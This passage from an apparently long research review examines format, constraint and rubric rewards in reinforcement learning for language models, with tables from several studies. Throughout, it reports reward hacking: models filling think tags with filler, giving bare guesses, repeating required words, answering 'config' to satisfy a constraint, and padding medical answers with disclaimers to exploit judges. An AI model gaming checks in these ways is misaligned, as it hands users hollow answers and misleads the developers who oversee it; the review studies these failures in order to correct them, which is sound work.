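OLMo2-7B-SFT, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote code in 98% of its answers, but it was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without. The plain format reward lowered its accuracy. The same reward combined with a ban on Python raised accuracy by 8.9 points.

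The gain from the format reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B also shrank with more training. After 300 steps it was 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 for the accuracy reward and 21.4 for a reward assigned at random. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an early account by co-author Nathan Lambert, put the format gain at 19.8 points, so the estimate has changed considerably between versions of the work.

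Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far a round of updates can change a token's probability. They show that clipping can favor outputs that were already likely, which for this model meant code. Clipping can't explain the results of Xin and colleagues, who made only one update per batch and so should never have reached the limit. Whatever the cause, anyone who reports a gain from a format reward should also train with a random reward for comparison.

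Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) in effect did this for one model in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. They mainly studied a method that rewards a model's confidence in its own output, and they used a format-only reward to check that the method did more than improve the format of answers. All six of their models had already been trained to follow instructions. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

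| Model (instruction-tuned) | MATH500, before | MATH500, format only | GPQA, before | GPQA, format only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 14.7% | 15.0% | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 49.6% | 53.3% | 20.6% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.8% | 55.8% | 24.7% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 74.4% | 75.6% | 24.4% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.2% | 77.4% | 31.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.4% | 87.3% | 22.5% | 34.0% |

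The MATH500 gains are small, as expected from models that already finish their answers. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. A score of 17.9% suggests that the extractor found no answer in many outputs, and some of the improvement there probably came only from answers becoming readable. Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained and tested on the same questions, except on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where the format reward never added more than 1.2 points.

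They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a random reward. Its average score on their five tests rose from 50.2% before training to 52.8% with either the format reward or the random reward, so this model's small gain may have had nothing to do with format.

### A run in which accuracy collapsed

A small open experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with half a billion parameters, produced a very different result. The prompt asked the model to solve a GSM8K problem step by step and put the final answer in tags. Training rewarded only the tags, and used 100 problems with eight outputs per problem and at most 512 tokens per output. The share of outputs with correct tags rose from 0.438 to 0.968 in 20 steps and eventually to 1.000. Accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.060 in the same 20 steps, and to 0.025 by the end.

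The scoring probably did not cause the loss of accuracy. An output counted as correct if its last number was right, so a missing tag could not make a correct answer count as wrong. In a separate check on 500 outputs, this method agreed closely with a stronger model's reading of the final answers. The experiment shows that a format-only reward can destroy accuracy, but with one random seed and 50 test problems, it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

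I suspect the model stopped working through the problems and gave only a tagged number, although the published scores don't confirm this. A bare guess never reaches the token limit, so guessing would have been the safe choice, as it was for the video model that stopped taking actions. A companion run that based 70% of the reward on accuracy and 30% on format did not collapse.

A bare guess would also have satisfied the checks in the other experiments, since a boxed 1 is non-empty, valid and easy to extract. It is less clear why Qwen2.5-Math did not learn to give bare guesses. A model trained heavily on worked solutions may rarely box a number without any working, which would leave few bare guesses to reinforce. Training also puts less pressure on a model to change if its outputs mostly comply from the start. Format-only training did shorten the outputs in the runs by Xin and colleagues, but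 it seems to have removed mostly repetition.

The later decline in the run by Shao and colleagues could be a slower version of the same drift. Even when nearly all outputs comply, the rare failures still cause large updates, and nothing protects accuracy.

A developer could check for most of these conditions before training. Sampling many answers to each problem shows whether the model can already solve it, and reading the failures shows whether the answers are wrong, absent or merely unreadable. The developer could also test whether a bare guess passes the format check.

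### How much depends on Qwen

Shao and colleagues ran the same rewards on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with the format reward, but the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse. In the February 2026 revision of the paper, they again urge researchers to test training methods on several model families, because large gains on Qwen can appear without real improvement in capability.

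The results of Xin and colleagues suggest that belonging to the Qwen family doesn't fully explain which models benefit from a format-only reward. Their three models from other families all improved, and all three had extra training in maths. DeepSeek-Math-7B went from 1.0% to 27.4% on MATH500 with a reward that contained no mathematical feedback, so it must already have had most of that ability. Xin and colleagues expect little benefit when the starting model is weak at the task. The model whose accuracy collapsed was also a Qwen. A format-only reward probably helps most when a model has learned a lot of maths but often fails to give an answer, a description that fits Qwen2.5-Math very well.

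Differences of a few points between papers should carry little weight here. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 49.6% on MATH500 in Prabhudesai and colleagues' tests and 36.8% in Shao and colleagues' tests. That 12.8-point gap is larger than any MATH500 gain from the format reward in the table of instruction-tuned models.

Qwen2.5 may also have seen the test problems during its original training, so that rewarding format helps it produce memorized answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in reinforcement learning to this kind of contamination. Xin and colleagues therefore tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets they considered clean. Its average rose from 5.2% to 14.6% with the format reward and to 16.3% with the accuracy reward, so memorization probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The evidence on the newest problems is mixed. On AIME 2025, Xin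 and colleagues found a gain of 13.4 points from format alone, which amounts to four questions, while Shao and colleagues found changes between −0.4 and +4.5 points when they rewarded something other than matching the true answers.

Two papers from 2026 continue the debate over memorization. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* examines the model's internal layers and concludes that spurious rewards activate shortcuts to memorized answers. Chen and colleagues, in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that such rewards can also help where there is no contamination. Neither conclusion carries over directly to format rewards, because a random reward is unrelated to correctness, while a reward for reaching an answer reinforces something that every correct solution needs.

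## Training runs that add a format reward to an accuracy reward

Most developers who use a format reward add it to an accuracy reward, which should stop a model from producing the right tags without trying to solve the problem. Several teams have trained the same model with and without the format reward, and their results conflict. It cut one search agent's score by a third but improved another search model's scores on every test its developers ran.

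### Tags without reasoning

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) give the fullest list of ways a model can satisfy a format rule without serving its purpose. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which from their statements. The model had to put its reasoning between think tags and its solution between answer tags.

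Under the early rules, the model sometimes skipped the think section, or filled it by repeating the question or writing "thinking process here". It also guessed repeatedly, put its reasoning inside the answer tags, went back to thinking after answering, and added irrelevant text to the answer. Sometimes it gave a correct answer in a form the extractor could not read.

Xie and colleagues call all of these behaviors reward hacking, but the label fits some better than others. A model that gives a correct but unreadable answer loses reward it should have received, and one that reasons in the wrong section has still done the reasoning. The empty think section is the clearest case of surface conformity, because the model produces the tags without the reasoning they were meant to contain.

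The team tightened the rules each time it found a new problem. In the final version, each tag must appear exactly once and in the right order, the conclusion must be readable, and the think section must contain genuine reasoning. A program can use pattern matching to check the tags and reject filler phrases that someone has already noticed, but it can't recognize genuine reasoning that way. The team also recommends ending the prompt with the opening think tag, so that the model starts inside the section it might otherwise skip.

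The final scores were as follows, assuming that a malformed output also counts as having no readable answer:

| Output | Format score | Answer score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, in format | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong, in format | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Malformed | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The accuracy reward gives the model an incentive to reason on puzzles it can partly solve, but almost none on the hardest ones. In a puzzle with three people, a random guess is right one time in eight, so a well-formed guess earns −0.06 on average. The untrained model solved 40% of these puzzles, which would earn 0.90 on average if its outputs were well formed, far more than guessing. With seven people, a guess is right one time in 128 and earns −0.47. The untrained model solved 2% of these, which would earn −0.43. If reasoning made a malformed output even two percentage points more likely, guessing would earn more.

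In the end the model did learn to reason. Its average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people rose from 19% to 89%, and its outputs grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 in the first thousand steps. So a model can improve a lot under a strict and fairly large format reward. The experiments don't show how much the tighter rules contributed, because they compare algorithms, starting models and the order of the puzzles, all under the same reward.

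Xie and colleagues also tried Qwen2.5-Math-7B as a starting model, but it tended to write Python code blocks, which broke the required format. Penalties for some kinds of markup did not fully stop this. Shao and colleagues linked the same habit in the same model to correct answers in maths. A format rule can conflict with the way a model solves problems even when nobody intended to restrict its method.

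### A box that costs correct answers

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train ten base models from several families on grade-school and competition maths, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They chose not to add a format reward after comparing this setup with one that gave −1 to any response that broke the required format, for example by leaving the final answer unboxed.

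The penalty hurt both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama, which followed the format poorly at the start, soon wrote much longer responses without getting more of them right, and its training then collapsed. Qwen followed the format from the beginning and did well for a while, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. Without the penalty, average accuracy on six maths tests rose from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama and from 40.3% to 55.2% for Qwen.

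Zeng and colleagues say the penalty does harm because it punishes correct attempts by models that have not yet learned the format. The arithmetic supports this explanation for the mixed group of eight outputs used earlier to compare ways of combining rewards. In that group, one output is right and boxed, three are right but unboxed, two are wrong but boxed, and two are wrong and unboxed.

| Rule | Right, boxed | Right, unboxed | Wrong, boxed | Wrong, unboxed |
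|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Accuracy with −1 for a missing box | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 | −0.71 |

With the penalty, training discourages three of the four correct answers and encourages two wrong ones. A correct unboxed answer scores one point less than a wrong boxed one, whereas an equal-weight sum would give them the same score.

This doesn't explain the later decline of the Qwen model, which was already boxing its answers. Responses that hit the length limit may be part of the cause, because they end before giving a boxed answer. Suppose four of eight responses are right, three are wrong but boxed, and one is cut off. With a reward for accuracy alone, the last four each get an advantage of −1. Adding the format penalty moves the cut-off response to −1.98 and the three boxed wrong ones to −0.54. Training therefore discourages overlong responses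 more than finished but wrong ones, which would make the reasoning shorter. Zeng and colleagues report the shortening but do not test this explanation.

### Search agents and the cost of each step

An agent that works over several turns can break the format in any of them. *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained such an agent from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The agent answers two questions at once by searching a copy of Wikipedia, and after each turn it discards everything except the original questions, a running summary and the latest search. The accuracy reward gives one point for each answer that exactly matches the reference, up to a maximum of 2. It already gives 0 for mismatched tags or the wrong number of answers.

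The team then tried an additional format penalty. If the agent used the wrong tags, its turn ended and it lost a point. The model learned faster at first but finished with a score of 0.466, compared with 0.709 without the penalty. The maximum is 2, so it answered about 23% of the questions correctly instead of 35%. Its longest sequences also averaged 515 tokens instead of 640.

Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that the penalty made the model learn the structure quickly but kept it from exploring better ways to reason, so it wrote weaker summaries. The training record of the run without the penalty points to another possibility. In the first 50 steps, only about 55% of the agent's actions were valid. By about step 150, the reward was rising but the agent was searching much less, perhaps because each search was another chance to make a format error. After step 200, it began to search more again,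 and the reward rose faster.

At a 55% success rate per turn, an agent that makes three searches and then answers completes all four turns without an error only 9% of the time, if errors are independent. An agent that answers immediately avoids errors 55% of the time. At a 95% success rate per turn, the four-turn agent avoids errors 81% of the time, so searching becomes worthwhile only after the agent has mastered the syntax. The agent trained without the penalty cut back on searching and later resumed it. A one-point penalty for each error would give an agent more reason to cut back and less reason to resume. This could explain the lower score and shorter sequences without any direct effect on reasoning.

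*FrameThinker*, the video model that stopped taking actions, was first trained on 2,392 worked examples that taught it the syntax of its actions, such as requesting the frames between two points in a video. When its developers added a format reward to the reinforcement learning that followed, the number of actions still fell rapidly. Teaching the syntax first, which the theory recommends as a protection, was not enough to offset a large format reward.

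Training on worked examples before reinforcement learning can lower the maximum accuracy a model reaches. Zeng and colleagues first trained Mistral-Small-24B on short worked solutions for 100 or 500 steps. When reinforcement learning began, the model was more accurate than the untouched base model, but it reached a lower maximum, especially after 500 steps. The model learned a style of solution from these examples as well as obedience to instructions, so training on examples of the syntax alone might do less damage.

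### Paying for the use of a tool

If a format reward makes a model stop using its tools, a developer might try rewarding tool use directly. *FrameThinker* did this, and its results show that a model can imitate visible effort as easily as visible format.

The team first gave a bonus for every attempt that included an action, whether or not the final answer was right. The model began to repeat the same simple action or pack several actions into one turn, and its reasoning degenerated into repetitive text. Giving the bonus only when the answer was right stopped this, but the model still took actions that made no sense. For example, its reasoning might call for one part of the video while its action requested frames from another. If the answer happened to be right, training reinforced the mismatch.

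The developers therefore added a rule-based check for redundant actions and for actions that contradict the reasoning before them. An attempt that fails the check receives no reward. The check improved both accuracy and consistency, but it covers only contradictions that a rule can detect. An action can agree with the reasoning and still fetch useless frames, so the team gave most of the bonus to a different action, which converts a time in the video into an exact frame number and always returns correct information.

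Another experiment added a small bonus for every extra turn. The number of turns rose at first, then training became unstable and the reasoning turned into meaningless statements, even when the bonus depended on a correct answer. The result fits the earlier prediction that rewards without a natural maximum are riskier, since this bonus grew with every turn, while the bonus for using an action stopped growing after the first use. It also limits the case for conditional bonuses, because they still reward anything that accompanies a correct answer.

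### Where a format reward helped

The clearest reported benefit comes from Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SSRL*, who trained models to answer factual questions by imitating a search engine. The model writes some reasoning, a search query and then the search results, all from its own memory, and repeats this until it gives an answer. Each part has its own tags. The rewards were:

| | In format | Not in format |
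|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0 |

Fan and colleagues removed the format reward in tests on instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Without it, both models did worse on every benchmark and their responses grew much longer. Fan and colleagues conclude that the format keeps the reasoning organized and helps the model retrieve stored knowledge.

The template itself may account for much of the improvement. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 35.2% on six question sets after this training, compared with 26.5% after reinforcement learning with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. For the larger model, the averages were 43.1% and 38.6%. These comparisons change both the prompt and the reward, so they don't isolate the effect of either. But they make it plausible that a structure of queries and results helps a model retrieve facts, and that the format reward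 helps by keeping the model within that structure.

Even in this successful case, the models wrote shorter responses and fewer searches early in training, while they adapted to the format. The 8-billion-parameter model later learned to break questions into parts and check its own work. An imitated search is less risky than a real one because no outside system can reject it and end the attempt, and a format error lowers the reward by only a tenth of a point.

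The tags were also useful after training because they matched the format of an existing search agent, which let the team replace the model's invented search results with real ones. With up to three real searches, the smaller Llama model's average rose from 35.2% to 41.9%, but the larger one's fell from 43.1% to 35.5%. A compatible format made real search possible but did not guarantee that the model could use the results. The team also kept the format reward when it trained models without reference answers. In that setup, the target was the most common answer among several samples, so software had to be able to read the answers in order to count them.

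A format rule can also teach a model when to stop. Tang and colleagues used a stricter rule about the ending to fix the 104-billion-parameter model that wrote garbled text after its answers. Their first stage of training had also encouraged long outputs, because it added up the updates for all the tokens in a response without dividing by the response's length, which gave longer correct responses more influence. The developers chose this to encourage reasoning in a base model that wrote very little, and later switched to a method that gives every response equal influence. The loose format rule was therefore probably not the only cause of the runaway length. Both runs had a format reward, so the comparison supports the stricter rule over the looser one but doesn't show that either is better than having no format reward.

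Like the strict rule about endings, the gate that stabilized the document-writing agent's training penalized a defect that the rest of the reward had ignored, in this case an unusable file.

In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used format rewards to make models reason in varied ways. They trained three small models on maths problems, drawing a prompt at random for each problem from a set of 13 (35 for one model). Some prompts called for reasoning inside tags, some for a separate section that checks the work, and some for free text. Each had its own format reward, worth up to one point, the same as the accuracy reward. They report that without these rewards the models did not follow the instructions and training still collapsed early.

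| Model | GRPO | DAPO | Mixed prompts with format rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.6 | 44.1 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.8 | 54.4 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.7 | 53.9 | 56.2 |

The scores are averages over five maths tests. DAPO, a revised version of GRPO, is the fairer comparison because the new method borrows some of DAPO's changes. Part of the new method's lead over DAPO may come from selection, since the scores appear to come from the saved version of each model with the best average.

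Lu and colleagues' explanation is that, with a single prompt, each update both improves the model's mathematics and adapts it to that prompt's wording, layout and reward. If the prompts vary, these adaptations partly cancel while the improvements in mathematics add up. If this is right, fixed format rewards in general may do harm because the model keeps adapting to one template long after it has learned to follow it.

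Lu and colleagues also found that simple checks were enough to teach the formats. Their program counts exact matches of the tags, gives partial credit when only some are present, and ignores their order, which the models got right anyway. The apparent conflict with *Logic-RL* comes from the two teams' different aims. Lu and colleagues wanted the tags to appear, and they took the answer from a box, so an answer could score wherever the reasoning went. Xie and colleagues wanted the tags to contain reasoning, and a think section with only a filler phrase in it would pass a tag count.

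### Why the results disagree

Each of these teams changed the format reward within its own setup, so the explanations for the disagreement come mostly from comparing studies that differ in many other ways.

| Study | Required form | Size of the format reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Answer in the required format, such as a box | Equal to the accuracy reward | Worse |
| Zhou and colleagues | Correct tags on every turn | One point per error, against one per right answer | Worse |
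| *FrameThinker* | Valid format while using tools | About equal | Less tool use |
| Fan and colleagues | Tags for reasoning, queries, results and answer | About a tenth | Better |
| Tang and colleagues | Tags, with a rule about the ending | Equal | Strict rule better than loose |
| Lu and colleagues | Depends on the prompt | Up to equal | Better, together with varied prompts |

A model's initial ability to follow the format clearly matters to some extent. The most direct evidence is that Llama-3.1-8B failed sooner and more completely under the boxing penalty than Qwen-2.5-7B, with the same algorithm and reward, although the two models also differ in mathematical knowledge. But early compliance is not enough to prevent failure. The Qwen model declined later, and the video model stopped using its tools even after being taught their syntax.

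In the two search projects, the small format reward helped and the large format penalty hurt. But Tang and colleagues used equal weights in a successful run with a trillion-parameter model, and the format score in *Logic-RL* was also large. None of these teams reports runs that vary only the weight. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' work on length rewards, where moderate reductions in weight changed little. As the earlier calculations showed, a smaller weight makes no difference in GRPO when every answer is wrong, but it can still change the choice between guessing and using a tool.

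These results give little support to the idea that a format that constrains the reasoning does more harm than one that only packages the answer. Requiring a box around the answer damaged two models, while rewarding the template used by Fan and colleagues helped, even though that template dictates the whole course of the reasoning. What a format requires may matter less than whether the model loses good attempts while learning it and whether the prescribed structure suits the task.

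The best explanation is that a format reward helps when it penalizes a real defect that the accuracy reward does not, such as garbled text after a correct answer or a document that won't open. In the search agent with the added penalty and in the video model, a malformed step already put the accuracy reward at risk, so the format reward mainly made it riskier to attempt a step. *InftyThink+* makes the same argument against a separate format reward for a model that reasons in rounds. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, the accuracy reward did not penalize a missing box, but the omission did no harm because the scoring could recognize a correct answer without the box.

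This explanation fits the results in the table, but nobody designed an experiment to test it. The comparison by Tang and colleagues comes closest, since it kept a format reward in both runs and changed which defects the rule caught. It is also the only one of these comparisons that used a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

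## Training against lists of constraints and rubrics

Format rewards for tags or a boxed answer check one or two things and usually accompany a reward for a correct answer. Open-ended requests, such as "explain relativistic speed", have no reference answer, so developers often train models by scoring responses against a longer list of requirements. Some lists contain only constraints that a program can check, such as "include exactly five numbers". Others are rubrics, which a judge model applies. Either kind of list can be the whole reward, in which case training gives no direct credit for anything the list leaves out.

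### Constraints that a program can check

Researchers call the first task verifiable instruction following. An older test, IFEval, has 25 constraint templates, each with a short Python function that checks whether a response complies. By 2025 even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) showed that much of this skill was specific to those templates. The paper's test, IFBench, attaches constraints of 58 new kinds to user requests, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, scored below 50% on its 300 prompts.

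The same functions can supply a training reward. Pyatkin and colleagues added several constraints to each ordinary request and trained the model with GRPO, rewarding it for every constraint it met. This reward did not depend on whether the response answered the request. One prompt combined a maths problem about a flower shop with demands for certain words, at least 972 words in total and six highlighted sections. The trained model output the required words in bold, over and over.

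To fix this, they added a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences to score the response as a whole. If a response met at least one constraint, it gained a point when this score was above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. The table shows the effect on Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. AlpacaEval 2 is a test of general answer quality, scored by a judge model.

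| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraints and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The reward model restored most of the lost quality, but it also cost about three quarters of the improvement on IFBench.

Much stronger models have the same problem. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) had three judge models rate answers from 1 to 10. On one request, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a full explanation that averaged 9.33. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". That answer averaged 2.00, yet IFBench counts it as a complete success. Among the frontier models tested, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers, although all of them answered well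 without constraints. Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation site, measures instruction following by the IFBench constraint score alone.

Comparing finished models can't show that training on constraints caused this. The OLMo 3 family gives somewhat better evidence, because the Allen Institute published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints and gave worse answers. But the reinforcement learning covered other tasks too, so training on constraints may not have caused the whole change.

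Yoon and colleagues therefore ran their own training in five settings: Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without a reasoning phase before the answer, and Tülu 3. They used about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each and rewarded each response by the share of constraints it met. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96, and it fell in all five settings.

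Some loss of quality may be unavoidable, because the judge rates each response as an answer to the request alone, and an explanation that must avoid repeating words will probably read worse than a free one. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the original model had already satisfied the constraints, so a better answer that complied was possible there.

The trained models had learned to write less, and the smallest model's answers shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, one trained model replied only "config". A shorter answer has fewer chances to break such a rule, just as guessing without calling a tool avoids the risk of a malformed call. The damage was greatest for constraints on individual words, which were hardest for the original models to satisfy.

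### Rewarding answers that would still suit the request

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to a missing term. By Bayes' rule, the most probable response *y* to a request *x* with constraints *c* is the one that maximizes

$$\log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

The verifier stands in for the first term, which concerns whether the response meets the constraints. The second term concerns how likely the response would be if the user had made the request without constraints, and the ordinary reward ignores it. Their method, CALIF, brings it back in four steps:

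1. Before training, the original model writes one answer to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone.
2. The original model scores both answers by their average log-probability per token, given only the request. The constrained answer's score becomes a lower bound and the free answer's score an upper bound.
3. During training, the original model scores each new output in the same way.
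4. An output below the lower bound earns the share of constraints it met. An output between the bounds earns that share plus 0.1, provided it met at least one constraint. An output above the upper bound earns nothing.

If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, the method gives no bonus and still gives no reward above the upper bound.

The upper bound is there because a model can raise its log-probability by writing something very predictable. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded higher probability, the smallest model produced long, repetitive answers. These are its results under each version of the reward:

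| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Constraints and a bonus for probability | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

When every output in a group meets the constraint, only CALIF's bonus varies, and GRPO gives it the same influence at any size, as it does with a small format reward. A bonus of 0.1 can therefore matter even though an answer of "config" can still earn a full point. Consistent with this, CALIF preserved quality at every bonus tested, from 0.001 to 1. However, a terse output still gets a large positive advantage if it is the only one in its group to satisfy the constraint, so CALIF weakens the incentive to drop the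 answer but doesn't remove it.

Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by 7.66 points to 34.64% and kept quality at 4.59. The ordinary reward raised constraint satisfaction by 17.95 points, but some of the extra gain was probably not worth having, since the ordinary reward often satisfied constraints by abandoning the request. On three other tests, whose rubrics cover content as well as constraints, CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the ordinary reward beat them in 14.

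A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, the more familiar remedy, worked less well. On the smallest model, a penalty strong enough to restore quality left constraint satisfaction at 23.00, barely above where it started. A bonus based on a judge's score was more competitive. For the 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning, training with a stronger judge led to better answers than CALIF (5.32 against 4.95) but lower constraint satisfaction (41.00 against 43.33). That judge used the same instructions as the final evaluation, which gave this method an advantage on quality.

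CALIF measures how closely an output resembles what the original model would have written, so it is better suited to protecting quality than to improving it. It also assumes that the original model answers the unconstrained request well.

### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

Rubrics can include requirements that no simple program can test, such as whether a medical answer explains when to seek help. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, place them in a line of work that includes checklist feedback, which rewards a model for satisfying a checklist written for each instruction. A typical rubric reward is a weighted share of the criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

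$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the judge marks it as true and 0 otherwise. Criteria for things to avoid have negative weights. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 2 for listing warning signs, 1 for plain language and −2 for recommending an unnecessary test. An answer that omits the ambulance but gets everything else right scores (2 + 1 + 2)/10, or 0.5.

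A judge can misapply any item on such a list, and training then reinforces the mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by using one judge for training and three stronger models, from different companies, as reference judges for evaluation only. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three reference judges rejected.

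With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward kept rising while the reference judges' scores levelled off. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. In medicine, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models trained with the weak judge showed about the same increase as the 7-billion-parameter model.

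The increase could come from noise in the judge's verdicts rather than from the model getting steadily better at exploiting the judge. Once genuine improvement slows, random changes in the verdicts make up more of the new credits, which would raise the share of wrong ones. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the decline was real but smaller. With the weak judge, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277, while with the strong judge it ended at 0.316.

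GPT-5.4 helped sort about 53,000 wrongly credited criteria into three types of failure:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit for only some of them. For example, an answer might list three items when the criterion asked for an explanation of each.
- In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer implied but never stated, or accepted a recommendation without the required reason.
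- In 29%, the answer was on the right topic or used a related concept but did not make the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. A better judge therefore reduces the number of errors but doesn't change which types are most common.

### When the list leaves out what matters

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can't penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. To look for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the one trained by the strong judge. The three reference judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

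The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model had changed:

| Quality | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that reward something for being present carried 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics, and criteria about errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the model went from satisfying 27.6% of the first group to 42.5%, while its share of the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and answers nearly tripled in length.

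Longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the presence criteria contained more incorrect claims, but the number of criteria met had almost no relation to the share of claims that were incorrect. The rubric seems to have encouraged the model to add material without making that material less reliable. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with a more balanced rubric to test this explanation.

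On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight is on errors and unwanted content, the original model's overall lead shrank from 1.02 points to 0.24. HealthBench also uses different questions, so the lead may not have shrunk because its rubric is better balanced.

### Changing how the list adds up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames the summing of criteria more than their content. When criteria are summed, a model can make up for missing the one decision that matters by earning easier points. The paper trained Qwen3 models on medical rubrics and evaluated them for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, and appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. For the 4-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell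 from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

The incentive was visible before training, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, which is no larger than the change from a harmless paraphrase.

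The proposed remedy, protocol-level rubrics, groups the 20 to 30 criteria for a question into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns credit for a dimension only if it meets all the criteria in it. Each dimension also specifies a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels this credit. Suppose ten equally weighted criteria cover triage (three), tests (three) and follow-up (four). One answer meets all the criteria for triage and tests but none for follow-up, and another misses one criterion in each group. If the criteria are scored separately, the first answer gets 0.6 and the second 0.7. If they are grouped, the first still gets 0.6 but the second gets zero.

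A language model writes the grouped rubric once, before training, and the training algorithm stays the same. The paper also tested simpler changes:

| Reward for the 4-billion-parameter model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, plus one criterion for answering what was asked | 34.2 | 33.7 |
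| Original criteria, grouped but not rewritten | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Protocol-level rubric, plus the same added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

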